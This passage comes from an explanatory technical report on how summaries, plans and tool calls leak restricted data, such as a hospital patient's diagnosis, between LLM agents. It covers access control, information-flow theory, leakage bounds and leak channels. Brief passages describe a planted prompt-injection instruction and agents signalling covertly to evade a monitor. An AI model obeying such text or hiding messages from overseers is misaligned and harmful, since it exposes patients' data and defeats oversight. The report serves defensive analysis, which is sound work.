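# How summaries, plans and tool calls leak restricted information between AI agents

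## How restricted information gets past an access check

Information leaks between AI agents when an agent with permission to read restricted data writes something that reveals it to an agent without that permission. This may be a summary, a plan, a message or a request to another program. A leak doesn't require an attack, and it can happen even when every permission check gives the right answer. Computer scientists have worked since the 1970s on the general problem of programs that read a secret properly and then pass it on improperly. Agents built on language models give the problem a new form because they hand work to one another in free prose, which can easily include more than the task requires.

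### Agents, pipelines and permissions

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop and gives it the means to act. In the loop described in *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), the model considers a goal, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats these steps until the task is done. Many of these actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, such as a database, a calendar or a mail server. The values that the agent fills in, such as a date, a name or a comment, are the call's arguments. The word "agent" has no settled definition, so this section uses a working definition from *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue goals on a user's behalf.

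In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents divide a job, and the downstream agent reads what the upstream agent writes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as two or more autonomous agents that decide independently, may hold private information, and interact through messages or a shared environment. Leakage between agents depends on that private information, since nothing could leak if every agent could read everything.

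An agent's privileges are the data it may read and the tools it may use. Organisations set these privileges through access control. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access control from authentication, which establishes who is making a request. After authenticating an agent, a system must still decide whether that agent may have the data it requested. A source access control is a rule on the original data that the system applies when an agent tries to read it. A derived artifact is anything an agent produces from data it has read, including messages, log entries and notes in its memory.

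### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital has two agents. A records agent may read patients' diagnoses. A scheduling agent may read calendars and room lists, but not diagnoses. A 26-year-old patient has Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, and the doctor wants a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The diagnosis is the protected attribute, a fact the scheduling agent has no authority to learn.

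The records agent reads the file and sends the scheduling agent a summary, which states that the patient needs a two-hour morning appointment within the next fortnight, must fast beforehand, and must take a bowel-cleansing preparation the evening before. The word "Crohn's" does not appear. The access log shows that the records agent read the diagnosis and the scheduling agent read the calendar, both of which are permitted. Yet people seldom take a bowel-cleansing preparation except before a bowel examination or operation, and a patient of 26 is too young for routine cancer screening, so few likely reasons for the appointment remain. If the calendar shows the same booking last year and the year before, a long-standing bowel disease becomes the most likely reason. The patient's age and the old bookings are side information, meaning what the recipient knows or can look up apart from the artifact.

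A plan can leak a diagnosis in the same way. Suppose the records agent writes a plan telling several agents to book the examination, wait for the biopsy result, and bring the next infusion forward if the inflammation has returned. The plan doesn't name the diagnosis, but few diseases call for a bowel examination followed by an infusion whose date depends on inflammation. The plan reveals that dependence because it has to state its conditions.

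The records agent can also make the booking itself through a tool call. It enters 120 minutes, the endoscopy unit, a fasting flag and a code for the preparation. The access system approves the call because the records agent is allowed to make bookings. The scheduling agent then reads the new calendar entry and can guess the diagnosis from these details. If the form has an optional comment field and the records agent types "Crohn's follow-up" into it, the scheduling agent can read the diagnosis directly.

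### Why the check does not reach the summary

Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, writes an access check as a function, auth(*s*, *r*, *t*), which returns "allow" or "deny" for a subject *s*, a resource *r* and a time *t*. In the hospital, auth(records agent, diagnosis, *t*) returns "allow", and auth(scheduling agent, diagnosis, *t*) would return "deny". The system never runs the second check, because the scheduling agent never asks for the diagnosis. It receives a summary, which did not exist when the hospital wrote its rules. A rule about the diagnosis does not apply to the summary unless somebody has given the summary its own restriction.

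Tallam also treats a whole workflow as a graph whose points are actions (retrieving, transforming, combining or returning data) and whose arrows are movements of data between them. A source access control applies at the points where an agent retrieves data. The diagnosis leaks later, along an arrow from a point where an agent has transformed what it read.

Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, had observed the same thing about ordinary software two decades earlier: access checks restrict the release of information "but not its propagation". They also explained why tighter permissions cannot solve the problem. To protect a file by access control alone, its owner would have to admit only programs that will not pass the contents on improperly, and access control cannot identify those programs. The hospital has the same problem with its records agent. It cannot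 withhold the diagnosis from an agent that needs it to do its job, and the permission does not guarantee anything about what the agent will write next.

Security standards distinguish between who may access information and where it can travel. A control in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-4 Mappings*, deals with the latter. How to apply that to agents is less clear. NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists as open questions how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated, and whether users have the authority to see the aggregated response.

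Surapani and colleagues propose checking authorization at every tool call instead of granting one broad permission at the start. This would stop an agent that makes bookings without authority. Whether it would stop a diagnosis included in a legitimate booking depends on what the check examines, so they ask designers to consider both a graph of who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and a graph of where content came from and where it can flow. In the hospital example, the leak appears only in the content graph, because the booking agent was properly authorized. After reviewing 89 primary sources, they identified runtime enforcement and limits on aggregation as the main remaining gaps.

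Summarising also removes the evidence that a later check would use. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, observes that a whole execution can become unsafe even when each exchange is valid by itself, because a summary or translation may lose the origin, purpose or authority that a later decision needs. The message about the fasting appointment contains a duration and some instructions for the patient, but nothing that would let a later check identify a diagnosis as their source.

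### Ordinary work as the cause

The hospital arguably authorised part of this disclosure when it asked for the appointment. Human booking clerks learn such things every day, and an agent cannot arrange a fasting appointment without knowing that the patient has to fast. Whether the hospital accepts this necessary disclosure is a matter of policy and cannot be determined from a log.

But messages between agents usually contain much more than the job needs. *MNC* (2026), a paper on private communication between agents, describes a similar scheduling case. Several agents know why their users are unavailable, and a coordinator needs one feasible meeting time, but a conventional workflow may request full availability summaries or an explanation of each constraint. Similarly, a tool may need only the action, and a memory component may need only a receipt that the work is complete. In the hospital,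 the records agent could send the preparation instructions straight to the patient, so the scheduling agent would need only an appointment length, a room type and a deadline. The room type would still reveal something, though less than the original summary did.

Agents often disclose too much in tickets, handoffs and comments because they describe everything they have seen, when the reader may need only a status or a next step. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), a test of privacy in tool-using agents, found more over-disclosure in these notes than in the underlying records of business workflows. Most offices would consider a complete handover note good work, but it leaks restricted information when the reader has fewer privileges than the writer, and the agent's task may not mention that difference.

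### How researchers have stated the problem

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that when agents break a task into parts, intermediate outputs such as summaries, plans and tool calls may encode sensitive information and carry it past explicit access controls. Because this risk comes from the design of the systems, it can occur in normal operation with no malicious actor. It is hard to detect because it comes from "semantically meaningful transformations rather than direct data access". This account appears in a revised version of their 2025 paper that cites work from 2026. An earlier version of the privacy section dealt with adversaries who compromise agents and extract data from them.

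They then generalize from the hospital example. An upstream agent with access to sensitive inputs produces artifacts that downstream agents with lower privileges use. Even if the agents share no raw data, the artifacts may encode the sensitive attributes or let a recipient reconstruct them. The authors add that the risk compounds as pipelines grow deeper and more varied.

They call this a common failure mode, but the passage doesn't report how many pipelines, runs or messages it was found in. The older work cited in support covers information flow in programs, statistical privacy and attacks that recover training data from models, and none of it measured pipelines of agents. The paper as a whole aims to describe threats that multi-agent systems make structurally possible but that have not yet been widely observed, so "common" is best read as a judgement about how such systems are built. The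 claim about depth also rests on reasoning rather than measurement. It could fail in some pipelines, since an agent that rewrites a message may drop the revealing detail as easily as pass it on. Benchmarks have begun to measure how often these leaks occur.

### Disclosure, reconstruction and attack

An artifact can reveal a protected attribute in two ways. The first is direct disclosure, where the artifact states the attribute. A comment field might say "Crohn's follow-up", or it might say "a chronic inflammatory bowel condition", which conveys much the same fact but would get past a filter that searches for "Crohn's". Such paraphrase is normal between agents. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of leakage in multi-agent systems, notes that a model delegating a task retells it in its own words.

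In reconstruction, the recipient infers an attribute that no artifact stated, as the scheduling agent can from the fasting, the preparation and the patient's age. The clues may also arrive separately. If a pharmacy agent requests a slot to deliver an infusion and the records agent requests a bowel examination, each request may be harmless alone, but together they may suggest the disease. Tallam describes a function *f* that combines permitted sources *d*₁, …, *d*ⱼ into a result *r*, and asks whether the person who receives *r* has authority to see it. This is harder to answer for agents than it was for databases, because *f* is a neural network whose behaviour nobody has specified, and the agents may choose the sources as they go.

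Both can happen by accident, unlike prompt injection, in which an attacker gets an agent to treat hostile text as instructions. The attacker either types the text in directly or plants it in a web page, document or tool output that the agent will read. For example, a letter in the patient's file might contain a hidden instruction for the records agent to copy the diagnosis into every booking. Deliberate hidden messaging is a separate problem, in which two agents might agree, or learn, to signal a diagnosis through word choice that looks innocent to a supervisor. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite experiments in which language models exchanged covert messages while equally capable models monitored them.

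The causes call for different remedies. Tallam argues that even if hostile text could not fool any agent, the system would still have to decide who may see the combined results, and that even perfect authorisation would leave agents open to manipulation. Tallam also reports accidental failures on a working enterprise platform. In one, a user's session failed to attach to its workspace, the software silently fell back to a login with wider access, and later requests reached data outside the intended boundary. No attacker was involved, and the fix was to reject the request whenever the session failed to attach. A fix like this would not help the hospital, because none of its checks failed.

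A transcript may not show which of these happened. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that information can pass between agents in ways that look identical to harmless interaction, even to an observer who sees every message. An accidental leak can also help a later attacker, who could compromise the scheduling agent and collect what it had already received. But the rest of this report is about leakage in normal operation, where agents do their assigned tasks and nobody is trying to extract anything. It uses attackers mainly to test how much a recipient could work out if it tried.

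## What an artifact can reveal: the theory

A system that restricts who may read a patient's file also needs a rule for who may read a summary of it. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, proposed that a result inherit the restrictions of everything that went into it. This rule is safe but strict, because it restricts a summary that slightly narrows the possible diagnoses as much as one that names the disease. Later researchers therefore tried to measure how much a reader learns from a result, which depends heavily on what the reader already knew.

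### Denning's lattice

Denning's model consists of objects that hold information, such as files or variables, and processes that move information between them. Every object has a security class. An arrow, *A* → *B*, means that information in class *A* may flow into class *B*, and an operator, ⊕, gives the class of anything a program computes from two objects. If a program computes a value from objects *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and stores it in *b*, the flow is secure only if

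class(*a*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(*a*ₙ) → class(*b*)

One of Denning's examples is a system with medical, financial and criminal records. Each class is a set of these categories, and ⊕ merges the sets. Information may flow only into an object whose class includes all of the information's categories. A letter based on a medical record and a bank statement belongs to the class {medical, financial}, so only a reader with clearance for both may receive it. In the hospital, the records agent's message to the scheduling agent draws on a diagnosis, so it belongs to the class {medical}. The scheduling agent has no medical clearance, so it may not receive the message, however discreetly it is worded.

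The model is named after the lattice that its classes form. Denning argued that the arrow must be transitive. If *A* → *B* and *B* → *C*, a program could move information from *A* to *C* in two steps, so it would be inconsistent to forbid the same move in one. For similar reasons, ⊕ must give the lowest class into which both inputs may flow, called the least upper bound. A finite set of classes with these properties and a lowest class is a lattice. If each operation is secure, any sequence of them is also secure, so an auditor could check a pipeline of fifty agents one message at a time.

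But a lattice can't express every restriction a hospital might want. Because ⊕ gives the least upper bound, an object that may receive *a*₁ and may receive *a*₂ may also receive the two combined. So the model can't permit the infusion request and the bowel-examination request separately while forbidding the revealing pair. To block the pair, the hospital would have to put one request in a higher class, which would keep that request from the scheduling agent altogether.

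### Explicit and implicit flows

Denning thought the main difficulty in enforcing the rule was finding all the flows. An explicit flow passes on a value, or something computed from it, as when the records agent types the diagnosis into a comment field. An implicit flow comes from the choice of action. Denning's example is the statement "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0", where *b* starts out nonzero. Anyone who looks at *b* afterwards learns whether *a* was 0, even if the assignment never ran.

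Suppose the records agent requests a reminder call only for patients with Crohn's disease. A request then reveals the diagnosis, and the lack of one reveals that the patient does not have the disease, even though the agent sent nothing. Plans and tool calls contain many such flows, because an agent chooses steps and tools based on what it has read.

A monitor that only watches what an agent does will miss some leaks. Denning shows this with a short program by J. S. Fenton, which has a secret true-or-false value *a* and two unrestricted values, *b* and *c*, both false at the start. If *a* is false, the program sets *c* to true. Then, if *c* is still false, it sets *b* to true. At the end, *b* always equals *a*. A monitor that marks a variable as restricted whenever the program writes to it because of a secret would miss this leak. When *a* is true, the program never writes to *c*, so *c* stays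 unrestricted. The program then sets *b* to true because *c* is false, and since *c* is unrestricted, *b* stays unrestricted too, even though it now holds the secret.

Denning's remedy was to work out in advance which variables a program could have changed, and to raise the security class of all of them. That is possible for a program with a few branches, but a language model could have written almost anything, so it is hard to see what the equivalent list would be.

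For agents, the cautious alternative is to assume that everything the model read may have affected everything it wrote. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at several universities and companies, including Google, describes this as the only assumption available at present. Under it, a model's output must carry every label found on any of its inputs. This soon leads to "label explosion", in which every piece of data has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Label systems built on the lattice have ways to limit this, but the rule by itself would stop the hospital's records agent from booking anything.

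### Noninterference

Labels track where information might have gone. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined what it would mean for no information to have reached an observer at all, and called the property noninterference. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, describes it in terms of security domains, which are parts of a system with their own users and data. One domain is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. For restricted data, the test is to run a system twice with the same public input *p* and different secrets, *s* and *s*′, and compare what the observer sees:

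view(*s*, *p*) = view(*s*′, *p*), for every *s*, *s*′ and *p*

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so for agents the two sides must be equal as probability distributions. A single difference between two runs doesn't show that the distributions differ.

Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture notes on the 1982 paper, emphasises the paper's distinction between a model, which describes how a system works, and a policy, which defines what security requires of it. The distinction suits agents because nobody can read a neural network like a program, but a tester can change the diagnosis in a file and see whether the messages change. Such tests can find a violation, but no number of them can prove that there is none.

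Sabelfeld and Myers similarly describe end-to-end confidentiality as a policy that an attacker who observes a system's output should not be able to infer its secret input. The techniques they review come from programming-language research and rely on analysing a program's text. An agent's behaviour comes mostly from the numbers a model learned in training, so those techniques can cover the software around the model but not how the model processes and generates text.

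Even if the hospital could enforce noninterference perfectly, it would not want to do so here. The records agent's message to the scheduling agent about a patient with Crohn's disease would have to match its message about a patient with migraine, with the same appointment length, room and preparation. Any difference due to the diagnosis would violate noninterference, so the agent could write the same message without reading the diagnosis. A summary can meet this standard and still be useful only if it uses nothing but the unrestricted parts of the file, such as a telephone number, or if the hospital is willing to give every patient the same long fasting appointment.

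Other useful systems have the same problem. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), point out that a statistical database must by design reveal something derived from its entries, even if those entries are confidential. Strict noninterference forbids both a request for a room and a complete case history, so the hospital has to consider how much each reveals to tell them apart.

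### Measuring a leak in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If a secret *S* takes the value *s* with probability *p*(*s*), its entropy is

H(*S*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*)

Uncertainty, or entropy, is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Eight equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions suffice to find the right one. H(*S* | *O*) is the uncertainty about *S* that remains after a recipient reads an output *O*. Mutual information measures how much the output reduces that uncertainty, and is given by I(*S*; *O*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *O*). Course slides from Aarhus University (2025) put this as "information leaked = initial uncertainty - remaining uncertainty".

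Suppose the hospital's clinic sees eight diagnoses equally often and offers four kinds of appointment, each used for two of the diagnoses. The two-hour appointment with fasting and bowel preparation is for Crohn's disease or a recent bowel infection. Before the message, the scheduling agent has 3 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis. Afterwards, two equally likely diagnoses remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the message has leaked 2 bits.

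Geoffrey Smith, one of Alvim's co-authors, proposed a different measure in 2009, which starts from an attacker who has a single guess. Before seeing any output, the attacker does best to name the most likely value, and succeeds with probability V(*S*), which Smith called the secret's vulnerability. After seeing the output, the attacker succeeds with some average probability V(*S* | *O*). Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio:

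L = log₂ [V(*S* | *O*) / V(*S*)]

In the clinic example, the chance of a correct guess rises from 1/8 to 1/2, a factor of four, so this leak is also 2 bits. If the calendar shows the same booking last year and the year before, the scheduling agent can rule out a recent infection. Its guess is then certain to be right, so the message and calendar together have leaked all 3 bits.

The two measures agree in the clinic because every message leaves the same number of equally likely candidates. They can differ greatly when a summary reveals a lot about some patients and little about others. Suppose a patient in a registry has one of 1,024 equally likely rare diseases, which is 10 bits of uncertainty. One agent always narrows the disease to a group of 16. This leaks 6 bits by both measures, and a guesser succeeds one time in 16. Another agent names the disease if it is one of a particular 512 and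 writes "other" if it is not. Its mutual information is only 5.5 bits, so it looks safer by that measure, but a guesser succeeds about half the time and the min-entropy leakage is about 9 bits.

Min-entropy leakage is also incomplete, because it counts only a correct guess of the whole secret. Alvim and colleagues describe a program that reveals the password of one randomly chosen user out of 1,000, where each password is 10 bits long. The chance of guessing the entire list rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ and remains negligible. The chance of guessing at least one user's password, if the attacker may choose which, rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances increase by a factor of 1,024, or 10 bits. Their framework, called *g*-leakage, lets the analyst specify what the attacker gains from each guess, including partial or approximate ones. They also argue for looking at the difference between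 the chances before and after the leak, as well as the ratio. For an agent pipeline, the simplest precaution is to report the chance of a correct guess before and after the message, since "from 1/8 to 1/2" is more informative than "2 bits".

### What later agents can add

Suppose the scheduling agent passes the request on to a notification agent, which writes a reminder to the ward. The reminder cannot contain more information about the diagnosis than the request did, provided that the notification agent has no other source. This is the data-processing inequality. If the secret *S* affects *O*₂ only through *O*₁, then

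I(*S*; *O*₂) ≤ I(*S*; *O*₁)

Alvim and colleagues prove the corresponding result for guessing. A chain of two steps leaks no more about the original secret than the first step alone, whatever the attacker hopes to gain.

The inequality applies to an ideal reader who draws every conclusion the text supports, but real readers miss some. A notification agent with good medical knowledge might read about the fasting and the preparation and write "probably Crohn's disease" in its reminder. This adds no information about the patient in the technical sense, because an expert could have drawn the same conclusion from the request, but a ward clerk who would have missed the clues can now read the likely diagnosis. A test that uses a weak reader or searches for disease names may therefore find more leakage at the end of a pipeline than at its start, without contradicting the theorem.

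This also limits how far leakage can grow as a pipeline gets longer, because repeatedly rewriting the same message cannot increase what an ideal reader learns from it. If a longer pipeline reveals more, the extra agents must have done something a designer can look for: brought secrets of their own, consulted other sources, spelled out what was implicit, or shown the material to more readers.

### What side information changes

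A message that reveals nothing about a secret on its own can reveal it fully to a reader who has other information. Let *S* be a secret bit that is 1 if a patient has Crohn's disease and 0 if not, with equal probability, and let *K* be a fair coin toss recorded as 0 or 1. An agent sends *A* = *S* XOR *K*, which is 1 if *S* and *K* differ and 0 if they are the same. A recipient who sees only *A* = 1 knows that either *S* is 1 and *K* is 0, or *S* is 0 and *K* is 1. These are equally likely, so the recipient has learned nothing about *S*. A recipient who also has *K* can calculate *A* XOR *K* to get *S*. In terms of mutual information, I(*S*; *A*) = 0 and I(*S*; *K*) = 0, but I(*S*; *A*, *K*) = 1 bit.

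Even without cryptography, a message can reveal a secret to one agent and almost nothing to another. "Same condition as the patient in bed 4" reveals the full diagnosis only to an agent that knows that patient's diagnosis. A leakage figure therefore depends on what the recipient already knows, and a tester who leaves out that knowledge may report zero leakage for a message that reveals the secret.

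No useful system can be safe against every possible piece of side information. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not learn without it. As Alvim and colleagues recount, Cynthia Dwork later showed that this is impossible for any useful database, because some prior knowledge would always turn its answers into a disclosure. Side information can also be wrong. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone extended min-entropy leakage to attackers whose beliefs are inaccurate, misleading or out of date. If the old bookings belonged to another patient with the same name, the scheduling agent could become confident of the wrong diagnosis, which might still harm the patient.

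A message that must take one of *k* fixed forms can multiply any recipient's chance of guessing correctly by at most *k*. Suppose the recipient's best guess beforehand, using everything it knows, would be right with probability *V*. For each form, the chance that this form arrives and the recipient then guesses correctly is at most *V*, so the total chance over all the forms is at most *kV*. A booking request with four possible values can therefore make a correct guess at most four times as likely, which is a leak of 2 bits. In the clinic, suppose each pair of diagnoses contains one long-standing and one recent condition, and the recipient knows beforehand only that the patient's illness is long-standing. Four diagnoses remain possible, so its best guess is right with probability 1/4, and the request raises this to 1. The XOR message has two forms, so its limit is 1 bit, and it leaks the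 full bit to a reader who holds *K*.

Alvim and colleagues call the largest possible leakage of this sort a channel's capacity, and they show that a chain has no more capacity than its lowest-capacity step. They also prove that capacity limits what a reader can learn about other secrets correlated with the one in the message. So an agent that can emit only four values limits what can leak to every agent downstream, if nothing bypasses it. Repeated messages raise the limit, since two four-way choices make sixteen combinations. Sending nothing also counts as one of the possible messages. Free text offers little protection of this kind, since a comment of just 20 letters and spaces has about 95 bits of capacity.

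### Leakage along a chain of agents

In the examples so far, one agent held one secret. In practice, each agent in a pipeline may have its own restricted data, and a designer might test each agent separately and hope the whole pipeline is safe. In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Amiri (2026) ask what such local tests guarantee.

They consider *n* agents in a line. Agent *i* receives the previous agent's output *O*ᵢ₋₁, a public input *D*ᵢ and a secret *S*ᵢ that no other agent can read, and it produces *O*ᵢ. Each agent has a local budget εᵢ, so that I(*O*ᵢ; *S*ᵢ) ≤ εᵢ. The total leakage is what the final output reveals about all the secrets together. If the secrets are independent of one another, and earlier secrets can affect later outputs only through the messages passed along the line, Asif and Amiri prove that

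I(*O*ₙ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ) ≤ Σ 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ εᵢ

If every agent has the same budget ε, the right-hand side is (2ⁿ − 1)ε, which roughly doubles with each extra agent. The first agent's budget has the greatest weight. Asif and Amiri conclude that early agents' leakage dominates the total and that designers should give early stages the strongest protection.

The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but the doubling comes from the proof, not from the pipeline. The same ingredients give a much smaller bound if one starts from the last agent. Write *L*ₖ for I(*O*ₖ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₖ), the information in agent *k*'s output about its own secret and all earlier ones. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total into two parts:

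*L*ₙ = I(*O*ₙ; *S*ₙ) + I(*O*ₙ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ₋₁ | *S*ₙ)

The first part is at most εₙ, by the last agent's budget. For the second part, hold *S*ₙ fixed. The earlier secrets can then affect *O*ₙ only through *O*ₙ₋₁, so the data-processing inequality gives

I(*O*ₙ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ₋₁ | *S*ₙ) ≤ I(*O*ₙ₋₁; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ₋₁ | *S*ₙ)

Since *S*ₙ is independent of everything that happened before the last agent, knowing it makes no difference on the right, and the right-hand side is simply *L*ₙ₋₁. Therefore *L*ₙ ≤ εₙ + *L*ₙ₋₁. Applying the same argument to agent *n* − 1, and so on back to the first agent, gives

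I(*O*ₙ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

The total leakage is at most the sum of the budgets. Asif and Amiri's Lemma A.2 already contains both steps applied to the second part, but their proof uses them after expanding the chain rule from the first agent. In that order, each agent's term includes its own budget plus everything the earlier agents leaked, which the sum has already counted. The running total therefore doubles at every stage. For three agents, they get a bound of 4ε₁ + 2ε₂ + ε₃, although ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ would suffice.

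For five agents that leak 0.1 bit each, the published bound is 3.1 bits and the sum is 0.5 bits. For ten agents, the bound is 102.3 bits and the sum is 1 bit. No general bound can be lower than the sum, because a pipeline can reach the sum if each agent forwards everything it received and adds a 0.1-bit hint about its own secret. When the secrets are independent, five such hints contain exactly 0.5 bits.

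The plain sum gives every agent's budget equal weight, so the theorem gives no reason to protect early agents more than late ones. There may be other reasons. More agents handle an early output, and Asif and Amiri support their advice with an ablation study in which they regularised only selected agents. But a hint from the first agent reaches the final output only after every later agent has rewritten it, and by the data-processing inequality, rewriting cannot increase what the hint reveals.

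### Where the bound fails

The derivation needs the public inputs to be independent of the secrets. Suppose the first agent sends a blank message and the second agent's public input happens to equal the first agent's secret, *D*₂ = *S*₁. The second agent copies its public input into its output. Neither agent has revealed anything about its own secret, so both local budgets are zero, as are their sum and the published bound. But the final output is *S*₁ in full, so the leak exceeds both. This does not contradict the theorem, because Asif and Amiri's assumptions exclude secrets reaching the output by any route other than the messages.

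It is not enough for public inputs to be independent of the secrets. Two agents might share a random public input *K* that is independent of the secrets. The first sends *O*₁ = *S*₁ XOR *K*, which by itself reveals nothing about *S*₁. The second calculates *O*₁ XOR *K* and outputs *S*₁. Both budgets are again zero, but *S*₁ leaks because the first agent's message already depended on *K* when the second agent used it. A sufficient condition is that the public inputs and any random choices the agents make are independent of one another and of all the secrets taken together. The secrets themselves may then be correlated, as they would be if two agents held different facts about the same patient. Knowing *S*ₙ can then only reduce what *O*ₙ₋₁ adds about the earlier secrets, so the last step of the derivation becomes an inequality in the right direction.

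Ordinary pipelines often violate the condition. Several agents usually read the same user request, and the hospital's calendar contains old bookings because the patient has a long-standing disease. One fix is to measure each agent's leakage to a reader who already knows all the public inputs, I(*O*ᵢ; *S*ᵢ | *D*₁, …, *D*ₙ). If the agents' random choices are independent, the same derivation then works with these larger local figures and limits what the final output adds for such a reader. In the example with the shared *K*, the first agent's leakage becomes a full bit, which is correct. A tester who gives the recipient no context may therefore pass an agent that should fail.

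The bound also applies only to someone who reads the final output. Suppose the first agent sends a random reference number *R*, and the second sends *R* XOR *S*₂. The inputs are all independent and neither message alone reveals anything about *S*₂, but anyone who reads both can recover it. A shared log or memory that keeps the whole exchange would contain both. Asif and Amiri write that their threat model also captures agents inside the pipeline that try to infer upstream secrets. This is reasonable for an agent that sees one message, but leakage to an agent that can read the history has to be calculated differently.

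### What the depth measurements show

Asif and Amiri also built pipelines of two to five agents from small open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned them, and tested them on medical and financial questions. To estimate I(*O*ᵢ; *S*ᵢ), they trained a second network to distinguish real pairs of output and secret from shuffled pairs. The better it distinguishes them, the more the output depends on the secret. This network may miss a dependence that a stronger one would detect.

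On the medical questions, with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and ordinary training, the average estimate rose from 0.49 with two agents to 0.70 with three, 0.90 with four and 1.05 with five. The other three models followed a similar pattern. An adversary failed to infer an agent's secret from its output in 42% of cases with two agents, but in only 21% with five. The later agents in the longer pipelines included a "privacy-aware rewriter" and a compliance checker, but under ordinary training these roles did not prevent the increase. Training agents to reduce mutual information kept the estimates much lower.

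Asif and Amiri take this growth as evidence that their theorem captures a practically relevant effect. But they averaged each agent's leakage about its own secret, and that local leakage doubled in these pipelines. The theorem concerns what happens to the total leakage when the local budgets stay fixed. Multiplying the averages by the number of agents gives 0.98 for two agents and 5.25 for five. If the independence conditions held, these would be upper limits on the total, and the true total could be much lower. A test of the theorem would hold each agent's leakage constant, add agents, and estimate I(*O*ₙ; *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ) directly.

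The measurements suggest that agents in longer pipelines exposed more of their own private variables, which the theorem doesn't predict. On the medical and financial questions, those variables were embeddings (numerical representations) of private prompts, internal routing states, or indicators of an agent's policy. None of them was a fact about a patient or a customer, so the figures do not measure how often such a pipeline would reveal a diagnosis.

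## Tracing where artifacts cross a permission boundary

The bounds in the previous section hold only if the calculation includes every route by which secrets travel, so a tester working on a real pipeline has to find those routes first. This can be done in five steps: list the restricted sources and fields, list the agents and what each may know, list every channel, write a rule for who may learn what through which channel, and compare that rule with records of actual runs. The tester has to write the rule before checking the records, because a record can show that a message contained a diagnosis but not whether its reader was allowed to know it.

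### Restricted fields and the agents' needs

Lahjouji and Colaco divide the data an agent touches into six surfaces: databases, files, document-search indexes, tools, agent memory and messages between agents. For each, they name the smallest units whose disclosure would violate privacy. In a database, these include table and column names as well as rows, since a table called "biologic infusions" shows what a hospital records about its patients. In a document search, they include ranking scores, which can reveal that a particular document exists. An inventory of confidential columns would miss these names and scores.

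For each agent, the tester should record what it may know and what its current task requires. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a privacy benchmark for multi-agent systems, lists what the task requires in each of 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Two specialists rated each sensitive field from 1 (definitely not required) to 4 (definitely required), and a field went onto the allowed list only if both rated it at least 3. The median scenario had 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed 3. A scheduling agent, for example, needs the patient's name and appointment preferences but not the diagnosis. Cohen's kappa for the specialists' ratings was between 0.75 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A hospital should therefore expect some disputes over its own list.

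An agent may be authorised to read more than it needs for a task. For example, a pharmacy agent may have authority to read a patient's whole medication history but need only one drug name to arrange an infusion. If the records agent sends the whole history, it shares too much, even though the pharmacy agent is allowed to read all of it. El Yagoubi and colleagues count such over-sharing as a violation because, under data-protection law, organisations should share no more than necessary, and because the surplus data can leak later. They distinguish it from a breach, in which data reaches an unauthorised party. A map that doesn't separate the two will show too many facts crossing a permission boundary.

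### The seven channels

El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish seven channels. Final outputs go to the user, and agent messages go from one agent to another. Tool inputs are the arguments an agent sends to a tool, and tool outputs are what the tool returns. Shared memory holds notes that agents can read later, logs record what the system did, and stored artifacts are files and records that the run leaves behind. In the hospital, the seven channels might look like this:

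| Channel | Hospital example | Who can read it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | "Your appointment is on Tuesday at 9:00" | The patient | Nothing new |
| Agent message | Request for a fasting appointment with bowel preparation | Scheduling agent | The likely diagnosis |
| Tool input | "Crohn's follow-up" in a booking's comment field | The booking system and its operator | The diagnosis |
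| Tool output | Calendar entries for this year and the last two | Scheduling agent | A long-standing condition, and any comments |
| Shared memory | "Bring the infusion forward if inflammation has returned" | Every agent that uses the memory | The likely diagnosis and treatment |
| Log | The records agent's reasoning about the file | Engineers and monitoring tools | The diagnosis |
| Stored artifact | Weekly list of endoscopy patients | Ward staff | Who is having the examination |

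One fact can pass through several of these channels. The records agent sends its comment as a tool input, the calendar stores it, and the scheduling agent receives it as a tool output. A tester who examines only messages between the two agents would miss the comment.

### The authorisation rule

Since a source access control doesn't cover derived artifacts, a rule for them has to name the attribute instead of the document:

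allow(*attribute*, *recipient*, *channel*) = yes or no

For the hospital, some of the entries might be:

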